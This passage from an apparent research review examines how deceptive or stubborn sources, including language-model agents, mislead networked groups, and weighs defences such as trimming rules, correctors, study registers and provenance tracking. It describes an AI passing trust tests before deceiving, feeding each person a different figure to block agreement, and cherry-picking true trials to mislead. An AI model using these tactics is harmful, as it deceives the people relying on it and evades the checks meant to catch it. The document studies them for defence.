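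Changing only how the agents phrased their messages also moved the final average by .12 to .43, depending on the model. A curator that rewrites messages between members might therefore do harm without changing the numbers in them.

The simulations also included stubborn agents that always held a credence of .95. Even when they made up 10% of the population, they moved the average by at most .15. If the others had moved halfway towards each neighbour they heard from, the stubborn agents would have closed about 79% of the gap in 30 rounds. But they often prevented consensus. The share of runs that reached it fell from 100% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 17% with Qwen2.5-3B.

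Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population instead of capturing it. The fragmentation may be partly an artefact of how the paper defines consensus, which is a standard deviation below .12. Suppose 90% of agents share a credence of x and the other 10% stay at .95. The standard deviation is then .3 × (.95 − x), which exceeds .12 whenever x is below .55. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, their presence alone can end a "consensus" against the claim, even if everyone else still agrees. The finding that they capture few others looks more reliable, because part of that .15 comes from their own credences raising the average.

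### Agreeing on a word

Passaro and colleagues studied a different task, the naming game. Two agents meet, each chooses one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using existing measurements of how four models respond to every possible memory.

When populations started with no shared word, network structure mainly affected how quickly they agreed on one. Sparse networks took up to twelve times as long to agree, but in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

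Network structure had a larger effect once a population had settled on a word and a committed minority tried to replace it. On a network with strong hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to replace the word was about 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were in random positions and 35% if they had the fewest connections. The share varied enormously between words. A handful of committed agents in 10,000 could replace some words, while a few words lasted until every agent was committed to the alternative.

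The three medians are nearly the same when measured in connections instead of agents. The average agent on this network has 8.6 neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each. Committed agents who make up 2.6% of the population and sit at the hubs therefore hold about 16% of all connections. That is also roughly the share held by 16% of agents chosen at random, or by the 35% with the fewest neighbours. The committed agents' influence seems to depend on how much of everyone's conversation they take up, which fits Golub and Jackson's result that influence can depend on a member's share of the links.

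The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A convention has no right answer, and the agents in the naming game score only by matching, so they mostly follow their neighbours. On a factual question, a model's training inclines it toward a particular answer in every exchange, which pulls all its copies the same way wherever they are in the network.

The methods also differ. Dhayalkar started with mixed opinions and varied the number of stubborn agents but not their positions. Passaro and colleagues started with a settled population and varied both. With 10% of agents committed and randomly placed, most of the conventions on their hub network would have survived too.

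### A stubborn agent at the hub

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deceiver's position matters on factual questions, using six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. One agent, which the researchers placed in different positions, defended a wrong answer for ten rounds. The researchers used questions that the other agents would all have answered correctly without it, and measured how often it led an initially correct agent to a wrong answer.

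In groups of six, the stubborn agent succeeded 65% of the time at the centre of a star network, 33% in a complete network and 24% at the edge of a star. So an agent's position can matter a lot on questions with right answers, even if the shape of a network of honest agents matters little.

Abedini and colleagues explain this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Let ψ be the share of an honest agent's settled opinion that comes from its neighbours instead of its own initial view, and let w be the weight it gives the attacker among those neighbours. In a group of N, the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion is

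$$r_{\text{hub}}=\frac{1+(N-1)\psi}{N}\qquad r_{\text{complete}}=\frac{1}{N}+\frac{(N-1)\,w\,\psi}{N\,[1-\psi(1-w)]}$$

When the deceptive agent is at the hub, w drops out of the formula because the other agents hear only from it. With six agents, equal weights and ψ at .6, its share of the average opinion is .67 at the hub and .36 in the complete network. A longer formula gives .26 at the edge of the star. These values are close to the measured success rates, but ψ was chosen to fit them. A share of average opinion also isn't quite the same as the share of agents led to a wrong answer.

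The model also fitted the agents' stated beliefs round by round, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation. When the researchers fitted it only to beliefs up to round 7 and used it to predict the last three rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. This is impressive for such a simple formula, although the last rounds were probably the easiest to predict because beliefs usually settled within ten rounds.

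Three defences helped. Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally reduced the attacker's success, but by less when the attacker was at the hub. Instructing honest agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive also worked for most models, but stubborn agents find it harder to agree even when nobody is deceiving them.

The third defence was a trust score. The system's owner tested every agent on ten questions with known answers, then told the others how much weight to give each one. Averaged over five models, the attacker's success rate fell from 22% to 7%. But if the attacker answered the test questions correctly and started deceiving afterwards, its success rate rose to 73%. When the owner kept checking answers on a random fifth of later questions, the rate fell to 22%.

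The students in the trivia experiment faced a similar problem, because their AI was helpful for ten rounds before it started working against them. A score based on an early test can protect a group from a source that is always wrong, but it can also give more influence to a source that waits before deceiving. The continued checks work only if somebody knows the right answers, and a panel choosing between two treatments doesn't know which one is better.

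### Pressure on an agent that decides for someone else

A clinician might have one AI assistant consult several other agents and report back, instead of reading their opinions herself. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A deciding agent read five peers' answers and the reason for each, then gave its own answer. Some of the peers argued for a particular wrong answer.

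One misleading peer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, but three lowered it a lot. On questions in science, mathematics and engineering, the model answered 47% correctly alone and 54% after hearing from five honest peers. It scored 51% with one misleading peer and 48% with two, which was still no worse than answering alone. Its score fell to 41% with three misleading peers and 20% with five.

Ko and colleagues instructed the deciding agent to base its answer on what the other agents said, so some of what the researchers describe as conformity may be obedience, particularly when all five peers were wrong. A person could give her assistant different instructions.

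A single misleading peer could have more influence by writing longer arguments. When its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, one deciding model's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions that contained enough information to answer them. Peers from the same model family could also be unusually persuasive. In several tasks, a Qwen model misled another Qwen model more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

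Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered 99% of one set of questions correctly when all its peers were honest, 67% with three misleading peers and 28% with five. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) did find that reasoning models hold on to their initial beliefs much better than other models. But it also found that they became far more persuasive when they shared their reasoning, so a deceptive source could become more persuasive in the same way.

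A single deceiver seems to do more harm in a debate, where it can answer objections and the others can repeat its points. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report that one adversarial debater lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Letting agents look up documents could make this worse by making bad arguments more credible, which would be consistent with how strongly web articles affected Yu's agents.

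Kraidia and colleagues also found that adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, but larger groups usually did better in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, so it would be unwise to rely on group size alone. The reminder's weak effect on Qwen3-8B suggests that simple protective instructions are unreliable too.

### How far this carries over to people

Some of these measurements can be compared with results from people. In Takács and colleagues' second experiment, 7% to 9% of people's responses moved away from a partner's opinion, which is near the bottom of the range for Dhayalkar's models. The committed minority needed to overturn a convention is about 25% in human groups, but ranges from 2% to 67% for language models, depending on the model, according to earlier work that Passaro and colleagues cite. An average over models would therefore be a poor guide to people, and so would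 any single model that hadn't been checked against human behaviour.

Networks may also affect people differently from models. In an experiment that Passaro and colleagues cite, people playing the naming game reached a common word when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each had four fixed neighbours. The simulated models nearly always agreed in that kind of network, though they had up to 100,000 rounds.

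Copies of one model also share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If five agents each had an independent 50% chance of accepting a claim, all five would accept it about 3% of the time. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the five GPT-5.5 agents unanimously accepted 43% of the claims. Part of the gap is because some claims are more believable than others and the agents read one another's messages, but shared training probably contributes. Ten clinicians who trained in different hospitals should be harder to fool all at once, unless they all rely on the same model.

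The biggest difference may be that the agents in these experiments had no experience of their own to check a claim against. They could read and talk but couldn't treat a patient, and because the things in the main study were invented, there was no outside evidence that might have contradicted the articles. The hospital manager, who runs no trials, is in nearly the same position, but the clinicians are better protected as long as they keep testing B.

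## Which network structures hold up best

Clinicians who keep testing B and comparing results are hard to mislead. The structure of their network affects how long they keep testing, how far a false report spreads and who can correct it. Changing who talks to whom may also be easier than finding out whether a source is honest. But a structure that helps against one threat can make another worse.

### Slow and fast networks

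Zollman's finding that sparse networks are more reliable concerns researchers. Weatherall and colleagues compared ring and complete networks of scientists to see how each affected the listeners in their propaganda model. When B succeeded 70% of the time and each trial had 20 patients, listeners formed more accurate beliefs if the scientists were in a ring. When B succeeded 55% of the time and each trial had five patients, the complete network led to more accurate beliefs.

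The slower ring gives more time to whichever side has the stronger influence on the listener. In the first setting, the scientists have a large advantage, because one average trial takes a listener from .25 to above .99 and fewer than 2% of trials are spurious. The main risk is that the debate ends too early. In a complete network, the scientists can agree after a single round, when a listener who hears from only one or two of them may not yet have heard about any test of B. A ring gives her a few more rounds to hear about one.

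In the second setting, 41% of trials are spurious, and the propagandist wins even against a listener who hears from every scientist. Suppose ten scientists are all testing B. In a complete network, an undecided scientist's confidence in B passes .99 after about five rounds of average results, while the listener's falls from .25 to .04. In a ring, the scientist needs about 15 rounds, and the listener's confidence falls below .001 in that time.

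So the Zollman effect can reverse for the public. But the fast network's advantage depends on the simulations stopping once the scientists agree. If the propagandist carried on after that, the listener in the complete network would also be below .001 by round 15. A fast consensus protects the hospital manager only if she decides when the clinicians agree, or if the AI stops sending reports, which it has no reason to do.

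When the biased source is one of the researchers, speed matters differently, and Holman and Bruner advised linking the honest researchers densely.

### When the public hears everything

Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, left out the propagandist. Their model has 20 scientists, who behave as in Zollman's model, and 20 citizens, who all start out favouring A. A neutral rapporteur passes every result to every citizen. Ferrari and colleagues simulated thousands of random networks of scientists, with B's success rate set at .55 and each scientist running five trials per round.

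When nobody distrusted anyone, more scientists ended up right in more tightly connected networks, but the public was less likely to. In the extreme case, where scientists never saw one another's work, fewer than half of them ended up favouring B, the right answer, but the whole public did.

This odd result follows from how scientists give up. If a scientist starts with credence c in a true theory and updates correctly on honest results, the chance that their credence ever falls below .5 is at most (1 − c)/c. For a scientist who starts at .75, that is at most one in three. Averaged over random starting points, including the half who favour A at the start, the chance that an isolated scientist ends up not testing B is at most 69%. The chance that all 20 do is below 0.1%, so somebody nearly always keeps producing evidence for the public.

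In a complete network, everyone sees the same results, so everyone can lose confidence at the same time. If even the most optimistic scientist's confidence falls below .5, testing stops and the public stays wrong too. By the same reasoning, this happens in at most about 5% of runs. A complete network also settles after only a few rounds, which may leave the most sceptical citizens unconvinced.

The two studies measured different things, although their results for the scientists look like opposites. Zollman included only connected networks and asked whether the whole group found the truth. Ferrari and colleagues included isolated scientists, whom nobody can correct, and counted the share who were right. They also used a much easier question, with B at .55 instead of Zollman's .501.

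Their results for the public are more consistent with those of Weatherall and colleagues than they first appear. When no one filters the evidence, each extra round of testing brings trusting listeners closer to the truth on average, so they benefit when the community keeps testing for longer. Extra rounds move them further from the truth only when a propagandist is winning.

When Ferrari and colleagues repeated the simulations with distrust added, moderately connected networks became the best. Their distrust rule was nearly the same as O'Connor and Weatherall's, with a multiplier of 2. People in sparse networks heard from few colleagues and dismissed some of them, while dense networks did worse because of the Zollman effect.

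Only a few networks persuaded more than half of the citizens, and when the researchers doubled the level of distrust, even the best network persuaded only about a quarter. Reducing distrust would help the public much more than changing how the scientists are connected.

The researchers recommend a clustering coefficient of about 0.6, which measures how often a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. This figure is hard to turn into advice because they give the ring a value of 0.5. The usual definition gives a ring of 20 people a value of 0, since no one's two neighbours are linked to each other. In a random network, the usual coefficient is close to the share of possible links that exist, so 0.6 might mean about 27 of the 45 possible links among ten clinicians. That is a loose reading of one simulation, which probably supports nothing more specific than "some links but not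 all".

### Where the AI sits, and where to put people who can correct it

A deceptive source at a hub reaches more people, but formal models give different results for how much this matters. In simulations by Rajabi and colleagues, the deceivers' position explained only about 4% of the variation in how long they took to win in networks with strong hubs, and 18% in networks made of local clusters. There were so few deceivers that they seldom occupied a hub.

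*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) proves that, in its model, whether a single bot can shift the network depends on how strongly the bot pushes, not on the network's structure. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports a similar result for language models discussing an epidemic. Opinion drifted in the same direction wherever the extremists were placed, but the size of the drift varied. Position had a much larger effect in the experiments that put stubborn language models at the centre of a star network, so it would be unwise to ignore position.

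Reach may matter more than the number of deceivers. In *Who should fight the spread of fake news?*, Riazi and Livan (2024) compared one central source that anyone in a population of 100 might hear with ordinary members scattered through the network. In every round, agents received honest evidence of their own and averaged their neighbours' views. They were more likely to listen to the central source if they already agreed with it.

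One central deceiver did more damage than a sizeable minority of scattered ones, and one central corrector usually did more good than scattered correctors. The difference was smaller in networks with hubs, probably because a scattered member who is at a hub is already fairly central. But against a deceiver pushing as hard as it could, a corrector had to be almost certain of the truth to restore even modest accuracy.

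When there was nobody to correct, adding a central corrector made the population less accurate. Riazi and Livan compare this to the backfire effect, but it may instead result from the set-up. Agents left alone become almost completely certain of the truth, so adopting the view of a slightly less certain corrector could lower their average certainty.

Choosing which members should act as correctors is a separate problem. Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, studies groups in which each ordinary member copies the majority of her neighbours. A few correctors always support the truth and a few planted members always support a falsehood. In large, densely linked random networks that start out evenly divided, the side with more links wins. If correctors sometimes make mistakes, the condition for the truth to win is roughly

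$$\sum_{\text{correctors}} d_i\,(2q_i-1)\;>\;\sum_{\text{deceivers}} d_j$$

where d is a member's number of links and q is the probability that a corrector is right. A corrector who is right half the time counts for nothing, and one who is right 75% of the time counts for half.

If all ten clinicians read the AI, it has ten links. Two infallible experts with six readers each would have twelve, enough to win. If each expert is right only 90% of the time, their twelve links count as 9.6 and the AI wins. Itkin's proof is for large networks, so this ten-person example is only an illustration, but it shows why a few widely read correctors can matter more than many with few readers.

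Itkin tested the idea on 25 copies of a small language model in a network with hubs, with six members planted to support the false answer. On average, it took about 1.7 correctors on the hubs to give the true answer an even chance, compared with about seven in random positions. When the correctors had to work out the answers themselves and were right 89% of the time, it took 3.8 on the hubs and 10 in random positions.

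Putting one fallible corrector on a dominant hub can backfire, because everyone copies her mistakes. Itkin's condition therefore needs a second one, that no single corrector should have more influence than the margin by which the other correctors are winning. A panel that replaced a deceptive AI with one trusted expert whom everybody read would break this rule.

A group is also harder to protect if it consists of clusters with few links between them, because the balance of links has to favour the truth inside every cluster that contains a deceiver. An excellent corrector at the larger hospital does little for the smaller one if clinicians at the smaller one mostly talk to each other and to the AI. In such groups, correctors should go where the false reports are, even if those places aren't the biggest hubs.

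Well-informed outsiders can also help. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) added well-informed agents to a network, each linked to four random members. In sparse networks, outsiders amounting to 2% of the population could change the outcome. In dense networks, it took about 5% for at least half the population to end up well informed. This fits Itkin's balance, since the outsiders' links make up a smaller share of all links in a dense network.

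The timing of correction also matters. Itkin considers a sparse network in which everyone has five neighbours and 10% of members push a falsehood. If the group starts undecided and copies reliably, slightly more than 10% of members need to be correctors. If the group already believes the falsehood, about 32% need to be.

Riazi and Livan seem to contradict this, because promoting the truth for ten rounds before the deceiver arrived made no lasting difference. But their correctors stopped when the deceiver appeared, whereas Itkin's stay in place. The effect of a single training session on misleading AI may therefore fade, while a colleague who keeps checking the AI's reports might be harder to overcome. A group that can't warn everyone has to choose whom to warn. *Network Prebunking Problem* (Furutani and Akiyama, 2025) proposes an algorithm for making this choice, which reduced the spread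 of misinformation in simulations on real social networks.

These results depend heavily on people copying one another. When Itkin gave the ordinary language models more evidence about the question, the advantage of putting correctors on hubs shrank until it disappeared. Removing the deceiver in Riazi and Livan's model restored learning, because agents still had honest evidence of their own. Yu and colleagues' language models, which had no such evidence, didn't recover. The hospital manager therefore has more reason than the clinicians to worry about who occupies the hubs.

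### Ignoring the most extreme opinions

Engineers face a related problem in networks of sensors and robots, where one faulty or hijacked machine can mislead the rest. They usually solve it by having each machine ignore the most extreme values it receives.

Suppose four clinicians estimate the success rate of B at 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%, and the AI reports 0%. The plain average is 40.8%. If the group drops the highest and lowest figures, the average is 50%. Repeated averaging would eventually bring everyone to the AI's 0%, but if they trimmed the figures each time, they would stay at about 50%.

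LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a slightly gentler rule. Here it is for a group that expects at most one bad member:

1. Each member collects her neighbours' current opinions.
2. If any are higher than her own, she discards the highest. If any are lower than her own, she discards the lowest.
3. She averages what remains with her own opinion, and the next round begins.

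An honest member never discards her own opinion, and she doesn't need to know who the bad member is or what the rest of the network looks like. In any network, honest members' opinions always stay within the range of their starting opinions as a group.

Whether a group's members come to agree depends on the network, and having many links isn't enough. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, give an example that can be adapted to two hospitals with five clinicians each. Each clinician talks to all her colleagues at her own hospital and to one person at the other. An attacker would have to remove five people to cut this network in two. But if everyone at one hospital starts with an estimate of 45% and everyone at the other starts with 55%, each clinician discards the single outside opinion as extreme, so no one ever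 changes her estimate, even when no one is lying.

The relevant property is called r-robustness. Take any two separate groups of members. In at least one of the groups, somebody must have r or more neighbours outside her own group. In symbols, a group S passes the test if it contains a member i with

$$|N_i\setminus S|\;\ge\; r$$

where N_i is the set of people she hears from. A network is r-robust if, for every possible pair of non-overlapping groups, at least one passes. The two hospitals are only 1-robust, and so is a ring, because if it divides into two arcs, nobody in either arc has more than one neighbour outside it.

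For one bad member, LeBlanc and colleagues give conditions for two kinds of liar:

- If the liar tells everyone the same thing, the honest members are guaranteed to agree if and only if the network is (2,2)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups, either everybody in one of them has at least two neighbours outside it, or at least two people across both groups do.
- If the liar can tell different people different things, they are guaranteed to agree if and only if the honest members' own network, without the liar, is 2-robust. Other researchers proved the original version of this result.

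*A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) still treats this kind of robustness as the basic requirement for trimming to work.

The difference between the two conditions matters for AI because an AI can tell each person something different. Imagine ten clinicians in a ring who all consult one AI at the centre. This network is (2,2)-robust, so trimming works if the AI tells everyone the same thing. But the clinicians alone form a plain ring, which is only 1-robust, so trimming can fail if the AI's answers vary. If half the ring is at 45% and the other half at 55%, the AI can keep them apart forever by telling each clinician the figure she already believes. The clinicians where the two halves meet discard the neighbour who disagrees and keep the AI's opinion.

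Building a 2-robust network takes few links. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a network is 2-robust if it starts with three clinicians who all talk to one another and each new member exchanges opinions with at least two people already in the group. Ten clinicians need only 17 of their 45 possible links, and the AI can then send each of them a different opinion without preventing agreement. Checking a network that already exists is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is computationally intractable, meaning that no known method is fast for every large network. A computer has to check only 28,501 pairs of groups for ten people, but about 1.7 billion for twenty.

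Rings can also fail without trimming. In *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field* (2026), members of a ring imitate their neighbours and receive a constant factual signal. The ring can still settle into a state where some members are wrong, even though a better compromise exists in which everyone leans towards the facts.

### What trimming can't do

Trimming limits the effect of a lie but doesn't remove it. In the example, the honest average was 51%, and the AI's 0% still lowered the answer to 50% because the group discarded the honest estimate of 54% along with it. The AI would have had the same effect by reporting 47%. Whatever it reports, the first trimmed average falls between 50% and 52%. The old treatment works 50% of the time, so lowering the average to 50% is enough to erase B's apparent advantage.

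A liar can do more in a sparser network over many rounds. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members in which the best-connected member was the attacker. Under plain averaging, the attacker pulled the others outside their original range of opinions. Trimming prevented that, but the attacker could still bring them to any value within the range by starting at that value and never changing it. Trimming therefore offers weak protection when honest members' opinions differ widely.

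The rule also discards honest experts' estimates. If the AI were replaced by a clinician who had studied a large patient registry and correctly estimated B's success rate at 65%, the group would drop her figure and the 48%, and settle on 52%. If she refused to change her estimate, the rule would treat her exactly as it treated the AI.

Experts can sway the group if the network meets a stronger condition. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes networks in which followers are certain to adopt the value of a set of honest leaders, even with trimming and a bad member among their neighbours. With one bad neighbour, this requires at least three leaders who agree, so a lone expert would still fail to sway the group. The group would also have to recruit the leaders before it knew which of them it needed.

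LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee that the honest members will agree on a value within their starting range, which can't be better than the opinions they start with. If all ten clinicians formed their first estimates by reading the same AI, the false figure would be in the middle of the range, and trimming would discard the estimates of anyone who disagreed. The guarantee also holds only if the group knows how many bad members to expect, so a rule designed for one bad member fails when an operator enters two AI systems under different names.

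Another reason for caution about people is that they may not follow a rule every time, as a machine does. A clinician may hesitate to ignore the most senior person in the room, or may always find a reason to ignore the same colleague.

### How the structures compare

No structure helps against everything, and the evidence for most of them comes from simulations.

| Structure | What it helps against | Main cost | Evidence |
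|---|---|---|---|
| Ring or other sparse network of researchers | Chance runs of bad results; also helps listeners if honest evidence is winning | Slow; gives a winning propagandist more time; may leave lasting disagreement | Many simulations, but the benefit to researchers is mostly limited to small groups with hard questions |
| Complete network of researchers | A biased colleague; propaganda on weak evidence, if listeners decide as soon as researchers agree | Everyone can give up the better option together | Simulations, with clear mechanisms |
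| Moderately connected network | Distrust between people who disagree | Slower, and most of the public may still be wrong | One simulation study with an unclear measure of connection |
| Correctors on hubs | Falsehoods that spread by copying | A mistaken corrector misleads everyone | Proof for large, dense random networks; small tests with language models |
| Correctors in each affected community | Falsehoods concentrated in one cluster | Needs more correctors, and knowledge of where the falsehood is | Proof for almost separate communities; simulations |
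| Overlapping links plus trimming | One member who reports any opinion, even a different one to each person | Discards lone experts; guarantees agreement but not truth | Mathematical proof, for members who follow the rule exactly |

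## Rules for sharing and weighing evidence

Even if a panel has little control over who talks to whom, it can decide what a report must contain to count and how much weight each source gets. Each rule below blocks some ways of misleading a group but not others.

### Reporting how many studies there were

Selective sharing can mislead a listener because she doesn't know what the source left out. By this report's own calculations, telling her how many studies there were can undo much of the damage, even if she never sees the missing ones.

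Suppose 20 hospitals each test B on ten patients. B succeeds 55% of the time, so about five of the studies have more failures than successes. The AI forwards only those five, which together have about 15 more failures than successes. If the hospital manager takes them at face value, they count 21 to 1 against B. If her credence in B was .5, it falls to about .05.

Now suppose she knows that there were 20 studies and that the AI forwards every study with more failures than successes. Each of the other 15 must then have had at least five successes in ten. The chance of that is .74 if B is the better treatment and .50 if it is the worse one, so each missing study multiplies the odds on B by about 1.49. Altogether, the odds become

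$$\frac{1}{21}\times 1.49^{15}\approx 19$$

The same five reports now favour B by 19 to 1, and her credence rises to .95. Seeing all 20 results would typically have given her odds of about 71 to 1.

Without the total, she can't make this correction, because the five reports fit almost any conclusion:

| Studies run | Studies the AI withheld | What the five reports imply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 21 to 1 against B |
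| 10 | 5 | 3 to 1 against B |
| 13 | 8 | about even |
| 15 | 10 | 3 to 1 for B |
| 20 | 15 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 25 | 20 | 140 to 1 for B |

She also needs to know how the AI chose which studies to send. Suppose the five studies had 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 successes. If the AI had 20 studies and sent every unfavourable one, these five favour B by 16 to 1. If it always sends the five worst, whatever they show, they favour B by only about 3 to 1, because some of the studies it didn't send could be unfavourable too.

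The manager probably couldn't detect the selection from the reports alone. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of selective reporting can badly distort a body of research without leaving any trace in the published results. To her, the five studies would look like honest trials of a treatment that works about a third of the time.

A study register can supply the total number of studies. Researchers enter each study before they know how it will turn out, so anyone can later count those whose results were never reported. This helps against both selective sharing and biased production, provided that people disregard unregistered studies. It doesn't stop anyone from registering a trial and inventing the result. It also does little about reanalysis of public data, where readers need to know how many analyses someone tried. Miao and colleagues' agents, for example, each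 tried 100 analyses and reported one.

A raw count can mislead too, because some missing results are irrelevant. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) gives the example of a woman who uses one urine sample for a pregnancy test and a drug test, then reports only that she is pregnant. The drug result has no bearing on that claim, but the other 99 results would if she had taken 100 pregnancy tests and reported only the single positive one. So someone has to work out from the register how many studies addressed the manager's question.

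Requiring a source to show a large share of its results doesn't always stop it from misleading people. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) examines claims that a new algorithm beats an old one when there is no real difference. Someone who can choose one dataset out of 20 has a 64% chance of finding a result that passes the usual 5% test. Someone who has to report half of the datasets can still make a false claim of improvement.

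### When silence is evidence

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, summarises Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom's classic result that a seller ends up disclosing everything if buyers know the seller is informed. In a process economists call unravelling, the seller with the best news shows it. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has worse news, so the seller with the second-best news shows it too, and so on down to the worst.

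Unravelling stops if buyers aren't sure that the seller has any evidence, because a silent seller may have nothing to show. Gao extends the idea to large datasets. A sender with bad news can drop results until the rest look like a complete dataset from someone with good news. This fails if the receiver knows how much data the sender started with, and the less certain she is, the more the sender can mislead her. An AI could therefore include a few good results for B among the bad ones it sends the manager, so that the set looks complete.

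In practice, people only partly correct for a sender's choice of which evidence to show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender saw whether the truth was "high" or "low" and up to 50 pieces of graded evidence. The sender could show one or three pieces to a receiver and always wanted her to guess high. Receivers knew how many pieces the sender had.

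Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more evidence to choose from. When they saw a single top grade, they put the chance of "high" at 82% on average if it was the sender's only evidence, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. For evidence of the same quality, receivers lowered their guesses by 17 to 28 points when the pool was larger. The best response to senders' actual behaviour would have been to lower them by 26 to 43 points.

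Even receivers who corrected perfectly for senders' selection of evidence would have recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When senders had three pieces of evidence and could show all three, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's guess was .59. When senders picked three pieces from 50, it was .15, and ideal receivers would have reached only .39. Requiring senders to show three of the 50 pieces would have made almost no difference, because they nearly always showed three anyway. Requiring an AI to cite at least three trials would probably fail for the same reason.

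*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which many people weren't sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A panel that waits months to see how patients do gets little feedback, so it would be unwise to rely on its members' instincts. Someone should do the calculation for them or get the missing results.

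### Pooling small studies before release

The obvious remedy for selective reporting is to publish everything. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) supports this with a model of how scientists come to accept false claims. In every case modeled, scientists accepted fewer false claims when more negative results were published.

Other researchers have argued that selective publication is more efficient. The disagreement is partly about how readers add up results. One opposing model assumes that readers consider only how many more positive studies there are than negative ones, or the reverse. But three positive and four negative studies can be strong evidence that a claim is true, because a false claim would rarely produce three positives in seven studies.

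The case for publishing everything depends on readers seeing what gets published. If an AI chooses what they see, each small study published separately gives it another result to use. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that scientists could combine their small studies before publishing, which makes it harder for a propagandist to pick out the ones with spurious results.

If the 20 hospitals combined their 200 patients into a single study, they would lose no honest evidence, and there would be a 93% chance that the AI had no spurious result to send.

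Pooling fails if the AI can separate the pooled data into subgroups. An AI with access to the patient records could report the result for one hospital, or for women over 60. Keeping the records private prevents this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

Pooling results can also hide a dishonest contributor. If one of the 20 hospitals used an AI that falsified its figures, the pooled result would be slightly wrong and nobody could see why. Separate results let people compare sources, which Weatherall and colleagues suggest as one way to spot a propagandist. A reasonable compromise might be to release the pooled result first, with every hospital's figures in one table underneath. The AI could still quote one row, but anyone who looked it up would also find the pooled result.

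### Counting each result once

A trial with 3 successes in 10 should lower an undecided clinician's credence in B from .50 to .31. If she reads five accounts of that trial and treats them as five separate trials, her credence falls to .02. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a similar reader, who carefully weighs everything she sees but never asks how advocates selected it. In the model, giving an item more exposure can work like repeating it to someone who takes each repetition as independent confirmation.

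The remedy is to attach each claim to the evidence it came from. *Symposium* (2026) describes a system that does this for communities of scientific AI agents. Every assertion must link to specific evidence or to an earlier assertion it depends on. Authors declare which parts of their work others may use as evidence, and they are responsible for that evidence being genuine.

English makes it easy to lose track of where a claim came from. *LaunderBench* (2026), which tests whether AI research agents keep first-hand and relayed claims apart, notes that many languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. English doesn't, so "B failed in most patients" reads the same whether the AI took it from the trial or from a blog post about it.

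The links have to lead back to the data, because two papers can analyse the same patients. The formulaic papers that Suchak and colleagues describe all draw on one public health survey, so ten of them wouldn't count as ten independent studies.

Tracking where evidence came from keeps a group from counting the same evidence more than once, but it doesn't stop a source from sharing evidence selectively. The five unfavourable studies that the AI sent to the manager would all pass this check, since each is a real trial with a clear source.

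### Chains of testimony and certification

Tracing a claim to its source also means relying on everyone in between. A clinician may trust a guideline because a committee approved it. The committee trusted a journal, whose editors trusted the reviewers, who trusted the authors' data.

Public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and unspoken trust. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) study how people and AI systems can exploit these chains. Anyone in a chain may have reasons to distort, omit or invent something, or to leave it usefully vague. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that the usual accounts of echo chambers and spreading misinformation don't capture this, because the deceiver uses the same commitments that normally make a claim trustworthy.

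Rules for sharing evidence can draw on inferentialism, a philosophical view on which understanding a claim means knowing what would entitle someone to make it and what it commits her to. An auditor can then check whether each speaker in a chain of testimony was entitled to what she passed on. For example, an AI might tell the panel that a "peer-reviewed trial found B ineffective". The reviewers may have confirmed that the trial's methods were sound but not that its result was typical of trials of B, and the panel is likely to assume both. No one in the chain has said anything false, but the AI has used the reviewers' approval to support a conclusion they never checked.

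It can be a mistake to treat each person in a chain as an independent chance of error, because a deceiver can look for claims that these particular people's checks would miss. If each of five people checks a claim properly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five do so about 77% of the time. That figure may not apply to claims a deceiver has selected.

*Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (2021) also analyses trust through networks of what people know about one another, and it separates trust in someone's competence from trust in her integrity. Trusting her competence means believing that she knows no more and no less than the truth. Trusting her integrity means believing that she says no more and no less than the truth. A selective AI never says anything false, so it would pass a test for lies, but it fails the "no less"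 part of integrity because it says less than it knows.

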